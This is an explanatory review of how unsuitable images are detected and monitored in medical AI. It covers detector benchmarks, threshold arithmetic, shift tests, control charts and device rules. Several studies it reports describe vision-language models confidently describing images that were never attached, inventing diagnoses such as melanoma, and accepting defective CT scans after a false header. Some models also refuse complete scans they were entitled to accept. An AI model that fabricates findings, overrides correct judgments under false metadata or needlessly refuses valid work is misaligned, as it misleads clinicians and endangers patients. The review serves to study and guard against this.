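| Model and permitted images | Descriptions | Unlisted disease | Wrong kind of image | Everyday photographs |
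|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR, retina | simple | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| FLAIR, retina | detailed | 66.7 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-ray | simple | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| UniMedCLIP, chest X-ray | detailed | 71.1 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | simple | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
| QuiltNet, lung tissue | detailed | 63.0 | 37.5 | 59.3 |

Detailed descriptions helped detect unlisted diseases, but not enough to screen images dependably. For colon tissue, none of the eleven methods and variants tested on QuiltNet had an AUROC above 57.2.

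With another version of the descriptions, UniMedCLIP had an AUROC of only 13.3 on everyday photographs, which should have been the easiest images to reject. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put all such photographs under one label with high confidence, as in the cat example. Meta CLIP, a general model that could not classify the medical images, rejected photographs with an AUROC of 99. A hospital might therefore do better using a general model to reject obvious mistakes and a medical model for the rest.

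Fine-tuning on 50 permitted images per label, combined with detailed descriptions, raised the AUROC for unlisted diseases to between 69.5 and 77.9. For ultra-wide-field photographs, however, the AUROC was 62.4, compared with 87.7 without fine-tuning. The study doesn't show whether text is worth using, because it lacks a comparison with established image-only detectors. A conference meta-reviewer recommended that Ju and colleagues add such detectors in future work.

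### Comparing the image with the question

A fixed list of permitted images doesn't suit a model that accepts any question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, instead use CLIP to compare the image with the question itself. CLIP divides an image into patches and processes them through 32 layers. At each layer, the software averages the similarity to the question over the ten best-matching patches. It then computes

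$$A = 0.50\,c + 0.25\,a_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,(a_{\text{late}} - a_{\text{early}}) + 0.10\,b$$

where $c$ is the final similarity between the whole image and the question, $a_{\text{early}}$ and $a_{\text{late}}$ are the patch averages for the two halves of the network, and $b$ is their trend across the layers. A low $A$ means that the image probably doesn't match the question.

The extra terms contribute little to the ranking. In one comparison, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.814, while the final similarity alone had 0.824.

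The researchers tested the method on ten collections of questions, five of them medical or biological. It usually detected images from a different collection, with AUROCs from 0.751 to 0.993. When they swapped in another image from the same collection, the AUROC was 0.626 and 0.497 on two sets of radiology questions and 0.566 on pathology questions. These low scores are unsurprising, because a question such as "Is there an effusion?" suits almost any chest film, and a gate given only the question and the image cannot detect that the film belongs to another patient.

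### Answers about images that don't exist

A failed upload is the clearest case of an unsuitable input. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 medical and non-medical categories, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

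Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, falsely stating each time that an image was attached. This resembles an automated system losing a file more than a user forgetting to attach one. "Normal" and refusals were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so some of the invented diagnoses could have sent a patient to hospital. The researchers also found that the companies' ordinary chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, but the same false statement seemed to remove this advantage.

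Benchmarks can penalise models for correctly declining to answer when an image is missing. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, includes a test with the images removed. GPT-5 models sometimes replied that they couldn't answer without the figure, while the other models almost never did. The main scoring rule counts these refusals as wrong answers, so a model that guesses gets a better score.

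Models also invent findings on suitable images. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five of six leading models described abnormalities on normal chest X-rays with almost complete confidence. An invented finding is therefore not a reliable sign that the image was missing or wrong.

### Asking the model to check first

Miah and colleagues also measured how newer models respond to unsuitable images. They paired each question with its correct image, another image from the same collection, an image from a different collection and a black image. In a plain prompt, they told the model to answer without explanation. In a second prompt, they told it to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, and to answer only if it was related. In the last method, they fed the model's classification, CLIP scores and pixel measurements into a trained classifier.

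The published "mirage rates" are shares of all inputs, and three-quarters of the inputs were unsuitable, so the highest possible rate was 75%. The table shows these rates as shares of the unsuitable inputs instead. Its last two columns give upper limits calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Model | Unsuitable accepted, plain prompt | Unsuitable accepted, check first | Unsuitable accepted, combined | Suitable refused, check first | Suitable refused, combined |
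|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% | up to 2% | up to 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% | up to 3% | up to 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% | up to 2% | up to 21% |

Asking the model to check the image first made a large difference and lost few useful answers. The plain prompt probably exaggerates the problem, since a model told to reply with only an option letter has little room to flag an unsuitable image. The combined system accepted fewer unsuitable images but may have refused more than a fifth of the suitable ones. These figures cover all ten collections, and some images from the same collection may have suited the question by chance.

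### Wrong body parts and swapped films

*MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could spot an image of the wrong body part, view, orientation or modality. Each task showed four or nine images, and the model had to find the odd one out or recognise that there was none.

| Reader | Odd image present | No odd image |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% |
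| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had the best overall accuracy. GPT-5 nano was wrong on 85% of the sets with no odd image, so if used to screen inputs, it would have rejected most good studies. The OpenAI and Google models in the test were older or smaller versions, and comparing images in a grid is harder than checking one film against a request. The results also depended on how the question was asked. MedGemma 1.5, Google's open medical model, found the odd image in 23.6% of multiple-choice tasks and 86.1% of open-ended ones.

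A model can't check whether an image suits a question if it barely uses the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced the X-rays with ones that called for the opposite answer. One model answered yes whatever the X-ray showed. Four others used the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

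*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that replacing an image with a similar one lowered the accuracy of four medical models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general questions. That gap is weaker evidence, because two similar chest X-rays often have the same correct answer.

### Degraded images and quality ratings

Poor image quality doesn't reliably lower a model's confidence. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tested 40 models on increasingly degraded medical images. Accuracy fell as image quality worsened, but the models' confidence stayed high.

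In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took cases that a model had answered correctly and degraded the images step by step to test whether it kept answering after the useful evidence was gone. Of three models, only MedGemma had enough correct answers for this test. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity predicted whether they would answer or abstain, with AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.994, but this does not show that those decisions were right.

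Researchers have also begun asking general models to assess image quality. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) introduced MedQ-Bench, which tests whether these models can recognise and describe faults in real, artificially degraded and AI-generated or reconstructed images.

The prompt for such a check needs careful wording. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) uses MedGemma to screen generated chest X-rays before they enter a dataset. Its prompt tells the model not to assume that the image is a chest X-ray, and to decide first whether enough is visible to assess. The model then rates visibility and artifacts separately, from 0 to 4. Disease, implanted devices and portable films don't count as faults in themselves, which should reduce the risk of rejecting images of the sickest patients.

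### An incomplete scan with a false header

*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a gatekeeping task. Avelar removed slices from 60 pairs of chest CT series that covered the same part of the body, by cutting off an end, leaving a gap or shifting the range. The models saw one image from each series and had to accept or refuse the pair. From the images alone, the two Claude models and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 VL missed at most 8% of the defects, but they also refused some complete pairs.

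He then added a header summary that falsely described the defective pair as complete. In this version of the test, missing slices appeared as black areas. The table shows how often the models accepted defects that they had refused when given the image alone.

| Model | Complete pairs refused, image only | Defects accepted, header shown with image | Defects accepted, header shown after first answer | Same, with a warning |
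|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55% | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33% | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 VL | 17% | 43% | 100% | 1% |

A neutral request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the models weren't changing their answers just because they were asked again. The one-sentence warning to trust the image if the two sources disagreed solved most of the problem for defective pairs. It did not stop Haiku from rejecting complete pairs when a false header described them as incomplete.

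Header errors are common enough for this to matter in a hospital. But a simple program that compared the pixels of the two series missed only 1 of 360 views with artificial defects, and Avelar doesn't recommend using vision-language models to check coverage. He used coverage checking as a test because slice positions give an exact right answer. He didn't test any GPT or Gemini models.

### Generated X-rays

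An AI-generated X-ray can have the right body part, view and quality and still be unsuitable because it doesn't show a real patient. In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists and four multimodal models to tell which of 264 X-rays were real and which were AI-generated (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2026). Half were AI-generated.

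| Image set | Four models | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Various body parts, fakes made with ChatGPT | 57–85% | 58–92% |
| Chest, fakes made with RoentGen | 52–89% | 62–78% |

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time. GPT-4o had made the fakes in the first set and identified more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did, but it missed some. The newest model, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the study can't show how well current models would detect these fakes or ones from current image generators.

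Only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew that the ChatGPT set contained fakes, they averaged 75% on it.

Even the better scores would be of little use for routine screening. If a detector correctly classified 85% of real films and 85% of fakes, and one film in 1,000 were fake, it would raise about 150 false alarms for each fake film screened. The safeguards that RSNA lists, which don't depend on judging the image by eye, include invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature linked to the technologist that the system attaches when it captures the image.

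## Thresholds, referral to humans and monitoring in clinics

Unfit images are usually rare in a hospital, so most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if it did well on a benchmark. Benchmarks contain many unfit images because researchers need many examples to measure how often a detector catches them.

Suppose a group of hospitals sends 10,000 scans a week to a model, and 50 of them are unfit. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of fit scans. It also accepts 48.8% of unfit scans, which is ViM's average FPR@95 for near-OOD images in OpenMIBOOD. Each week the detector flags about 498 of the 9,950 fit scans and 26 of the 50 unfit ones, so about one flag in 20 is correct. It lets the other 24 unfit scans through.

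If $\pi$ is the share of scans that are unfit, $r$ the share of unfit scans that the detector catches and $a$ the share of fit scans that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

The same detector at the same threshold gives very different results as $\pi$ changes:

| Unfit scans per 10,000 | Unfit scans caught | Fit scans flagged | Flags that are right |
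|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 26 | 498 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 256 | 475 | 35% |

Catching more of the unfit scans wouldn't solve this on its own. Even a detector that caught all 50 would be right on only one flag in 11 if it still flagged 5% of the fit scans.

### Setting a threshold

Flagging may be acceptable even if few flags are correct. If checking a scan costs $c$ and letting an unfit one through does harm $L$ on average, a check is worthwhile when the chance that the scan is unfit exceeds $c/L$. If the harm is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%. The harm is probably small when a radiologist reads every scan and would notice a knee on a chest list. It is much larger when the model sends results straight to patients.

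The usual 95% setting ignores both the harm and the staff available. A hospital could instead choose its own threshold as follows:

1. Collect recent scans from every scanner that will supply the model, and have someone remove the unfit ones.
2. Run the detector on the rest and sort the scores.
3. Work out how many flags staff can check. At two minutes each, the roughly 520 flags in the example would take more than 17 hours a week. Five hours would cover 150 flags, so the threshold should be the score that about 1.5% of scans exceed.
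4. Run the detector on known unfit scans, such as past routing mistakes, to see how many it still catches. The published FPR@95 can't answer this, because it applies only to a threshold that accepts 95% of fit scans.
5. Run the whole system for a few weeks without acting on the flags.

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) describes a similar trial period for diagnostic tools in its guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. During this period, which it calls "shadow mode", clinicians can't see the AI results.

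The first step needs a fairly large sample. With 200 fit scans, a threshold meant to flag 5% could easily flag 2% to 8% of later scans, or 200 to 800 a week in the example. With 2,000 scans, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. The hospital should also compare flag rates between scanners and age groups. If one older scanner produces most of the false alarms, its patients will wait longer needlessly.

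### Ordering the gates

Running the fastest checks first saves computation, because the slower ones then have fewer scans to process. A rule on the patient's age or the modality tag takes almost no computation. A small network that checks body part and view could come next, then a quality check, and then a distance score from the diagnostic model's features. A method as slow as DIsoN, which takes 40 seconds or more per image, would need at least 111 hours of computing for 10,000 scans. Checking only the 520 flagged scans would take about six hours at that speed. This second check could remove some false alarms, but it couldn't catch the 24 unfit scans that the earlier detector had accepted.

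False alarms add up across gates. If three gates each accept 95% of fit scans and their errors are independent, together they flag 14% of fit scans, or about 1,400 of 10,000 a week. To keep the total near 5%, each gate could flag only about 1.7%.

The checks that need the least compute shouldn't always run first. Header tags are often wrong, so a suspicious body-part tag should lead to a check of the pixels rather than an immediate rejection. A quality check has to run while the patient is still in the room, even if a check that needs less compute could run later on the hospital's server.

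### After a flag

A retake is the obvious response when something went wrong during imaging and the patient is still there. In the IDx-DR trial, retakes and eye drops produced adequate photographs for most patients whose first ones had failed. But another X-ray or CT scan means more radiation, and a retake can't correct a routing mistake or help the model label a disease it has no label for. Retake requests sent after the patient has left often go unanswered, as in the melanoma study. Staff may also get around a strict image-quality check, as some nurses in Thailand did by editing rejected photographs.

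The second option is to have a human read the image without the model's answer, so that a wrong answer can't influence the reader. This adds little work if a radiologist reads every scan anyway. It can be dangerous if the model is also used to choose which scans the radiologist reads first.

A case study in guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists describes an emergency department that used an AI tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the reading list. The tool was not approved for children and did not move up the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but didn't report it, assuming that the tool would. A radiologist found the scan several hours later. The guidance calls the case hypothetical in one place and an anonymised clinical example in another, so the case can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

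The harm in this case occurred because the scan stayed in its ordinary place on the list and nobody was told that the tool hadn't assessed it. The department solved this by putting every child's head CT at the top of the list. More generally, a withheld answer should appear as "not analysed", with a reason, and an urgent scan should move up the list when the model can't assess it.

The third option is to show the answer with a warning. Readers then still see the model's correct answers on the 498 fit scans that the detector flags needlessly. This works only if readers take the warnings seriously, and they may stop doing so if 19 of every 20 are needless. Tests of the Ensembled Monitoring Model suggest using warnings selectively, because warnings on negative answers were worthwhile only where bleeding was fairly common. A hospital can check how its own readers respond by recording how often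 they overrule the model with and without a warning, and how often they are right to do so.

### Detecting a shift across many images

Averaging detector scores over many scans can reveal a change too small to notice in one scan. Suppose the scores of fit scans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanning protocol raises every score by 0.2. A threshold that used to flag 5% of scans now flags 7.4%, and no one could identify the cause from a single flag. The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 scans this is 0.032, so a rise of 0.2 in the average is more than six standard deviations and almost certainly not due to chance.

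Some shifts don't involve any unfamiliar images, such as when developers test a model on equal numbers of men and women and a clinic then uses it only for women. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call this a subgroup shift and argue that detectors that check one image at a time are unsuitable for finding it.

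Researchers used 130,486 retinal photographs from California and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy. Its sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could change how much disease it misses. The lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test photographs, and the model was weak overall, with a sensitivity of 0.66.

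To detect such changes, Koch and colleagues used two-sample tests, which estimate whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The most successful one works as follows:

1. Take one set of images from the original validation data and one from the clinic, and split each into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a network to tell the two sources apart. This needs no disease labels.
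3. Run the network on the test parts, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ from validation and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from the clinic, and compare its average outputs:

$$t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j)$$

4. Shuffle the source labels many times and recalculate $t$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, report a shift.

For example, suppose four validation images score 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and four clinic images score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. There are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four. Only two of them, the real division and the same one with the groups swapped, give a difference this large. That is 2.9%, so the test detects a shift.

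The table shows how often the test detected a shift when the network had 1,000 training images from each source. In each case, the "clinic" photographs all came from the named group.

| Clinic photographs | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Lowest acceptable quality | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
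| Women | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The detection rate for women was no better than the 5% false-alarm rate, but it rose to 79% with 30,000 training images. Detecting photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the validation data, took only about 100 training images and 50 test images.

A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would need 15 days to collect 1,500, so this test can't give an immediate warning. The clinic would probably need longer, because real changes are rarely as complete as these and Koch and colleagues found milder shifts harder to detect. A weekly test at the 5% significance level would also raise two or three false alarms a year if nothing had changed.

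A hospital that can't train a network could compare the diagnostic model's outputs instead. For each disease grade $c$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two curves:

$$t_c = \max_{s} \left| F_{X,c}(s) - F_{Y,c}(s) \right|$$

Here $F_{X,c}(s)$ is the share of validation images for which the model gives grade $c$ a probability of at most $s$, and $F_{Y,c}(s)$ is the same share for the clinic's images. With five grades, each test uses a significance level of 1% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. This method did well for patients with other eye diseases but was weaker on most other shifts. It can miss any change that does not affect the model's outputs.

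*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists several alternatives, including the Anderson–Darling test. This test gives more weight to extreme values, so it could help when a few very unusual images appear among many ordinary ones.

A detected shift doesn't necessarily mean the model performs worse. In Koch and colleagues' data, the model's sensitivity was 0.67 on excellent photographs and 0.66 on barely adequate ones, although its accuracy across all five grades fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Sensitivity was higher for patients with other eye diseases than for those without (0.82 against 0.58), but so was the false-alarm rate. To find out how a shift has affected performance, someone has to label a sample of the new images and measure the model's errors.

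### Control charts

A two-sample test compares two batches, while a control chart tracks a measurement from day to day and raises an alarm when the value leaves its normal range. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), from the FDA and two universities, compared two kinds of control chart in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Both charts use $x_i$, the daily average of a score for how closely each image's features resemble those of the training images.

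The simpler chart raises an alarm when $x_i$ is more than three standard deviations ($3\sigma$) from the normal mean $\mu_0$. The other, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up smaller deviations:

$$S_i^{+} = \max(0,\; S_{i-1}^{+} + x_i - \mu_0 - k) \qquad S_i^{-} = \min(0,\; S_{i-1}^{-} + x_i - \mu_0 + k)$$

Both CUSUM sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when $S^{+}$ rises above $h$ or $S^{-}$ falls below $-h$. The allowance $k$, often $\sigma/2$, stops ordinary variation from accumulating, and $h$ is commonly $4\sigma$. With these values, if the daily average stays $1.5\sigma$ too high, $S^{+}$ grows by $\sigma$ a day and passes $4\sigma$ on the fifth day, while the simpler chart would never raise an alarm.

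Zamzmi and colleagues simulated two months of 100 images a day, with more OOD images in the second month. When CT slices from the wrong viewing plane rose from at most 1% of images to 3–5%, CUSUM raised an alarm after two days. The $3\sigma$ chart raised one on day 34, but most later days stayed within its limits. When images other than chest X-rays rose to 2–4% of a chest X-ray stream, CUSUM raised an alarm on the first day.

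The comparison may be unfair to the $3\sigma$ chart. As the paper describes it, the chart's limits came from the spread of single images, while the chart plotted averages of 100 images. If the images were independent, those limits would be ten times too wide. The CT detector was also trained on examples of the wrong viewing planes.

In a third simulation, children's films made up 3% to 5% of a stream of otherwise adult films in the second month. CUSUM raised an alarm within a day, but it had also raised false alarms before the change. Applied to one film at a time, the detector flagged 85.4% of the children's films, but also 85.2% of films from a Spanish hospital's collection, so it may have been responding to the source of the children's films rather than to age. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that an alarm doesn't identify the cause.

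*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the hospital, the developer, IT staff and statisticians investigate alarms together. They could first check whether anyone has changed a scanner, its software or the model.

### What hospitals should monitor

The Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to monitor whether staff use the AI as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The College recommends tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree, comparing results across scanners, and watching for changes in the patient population. Manufacturers should report processing times and failure rates.

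One warning sign the guidance describes is a rise in disagreement about pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) from 3% to 8% over two audits. With 100 cases in each audit, that would be a rise from 3 cases to 8, which could easily be due to chance, but with 500 cases in each, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. A department therefore has to choose its audit size together with the increase it will treat as a warning.

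Two of the guidance's case studies involve software updates. In one, an AI tool for breast screening flagged nearly 50% of studies for recall after an upgrade to a mammography system, three times the previous rate. The new software had changed the contrast and processing of the images, and a new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal. A two-sample test might have detected the change in the images, but a simple chart of the recall rate would have been enough to reveal the problem.

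In the other case, the update changed the AI itself, a tool that measures lung nodules on CT. When the hospital ran both versions on the same scans, they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. Checking the incoming images could not have revealed this problem, because the images were the same. Hospitals therefore need to monitor the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

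For children, the Royal College advises departments to have the manufacturer confirm in writing which patient groups it has validated the tool for. The College cites a study in which it was unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children. Once the manufacturer has confirmed the approved age range, the department can set a rule that checks the patient's age in the image header against it.

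### Device rules and rejected images

In the United States, the FDA regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most through a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labelling describe which images, scanners and acquisition protocols are compatible with a device. If missing inputs could prevent the device from giving a result, the labelling should explain the effect on performance. It should also list known limitations, and describe monitoring tools where safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital. A hospital could turn many of these details into rules that check image headers. The recommendations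 on inputs don't include reporting how often the device rejects images. The document is a non-binding draft, which the FDA still labelled "not for implementation" in July 2026.

US policy on monitoring after release is unsettled too. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this, according to the Congressional Research Service, while some stakeholders say its existing powers are enough. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI that covers monitoring, but the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the paper sets no regulatory expectations.

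According to Koch and colleagues' summary, the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system throughout a device's lifetime, investigate problems, take any necessary corrective action and inform the authorities. The articles they summarise don't prescribe a particular detector or shift test. Koch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could run two-sample tests periodically as part of this system, which would require access to images from the hospitals that use the device.

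Published trials of eye screening often report the share of ungradable images, but for other products a hospital may have to ask the supplier. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests asking suppliers about failure rates, but a single rate could combine software crashes, missing files and images that an input check rejected. Separate counts by reason, scanner and patient age would be more useful, because a hospital could then see whether it needs to repair a connection, retrain an operator or find another way to examine certain patients.
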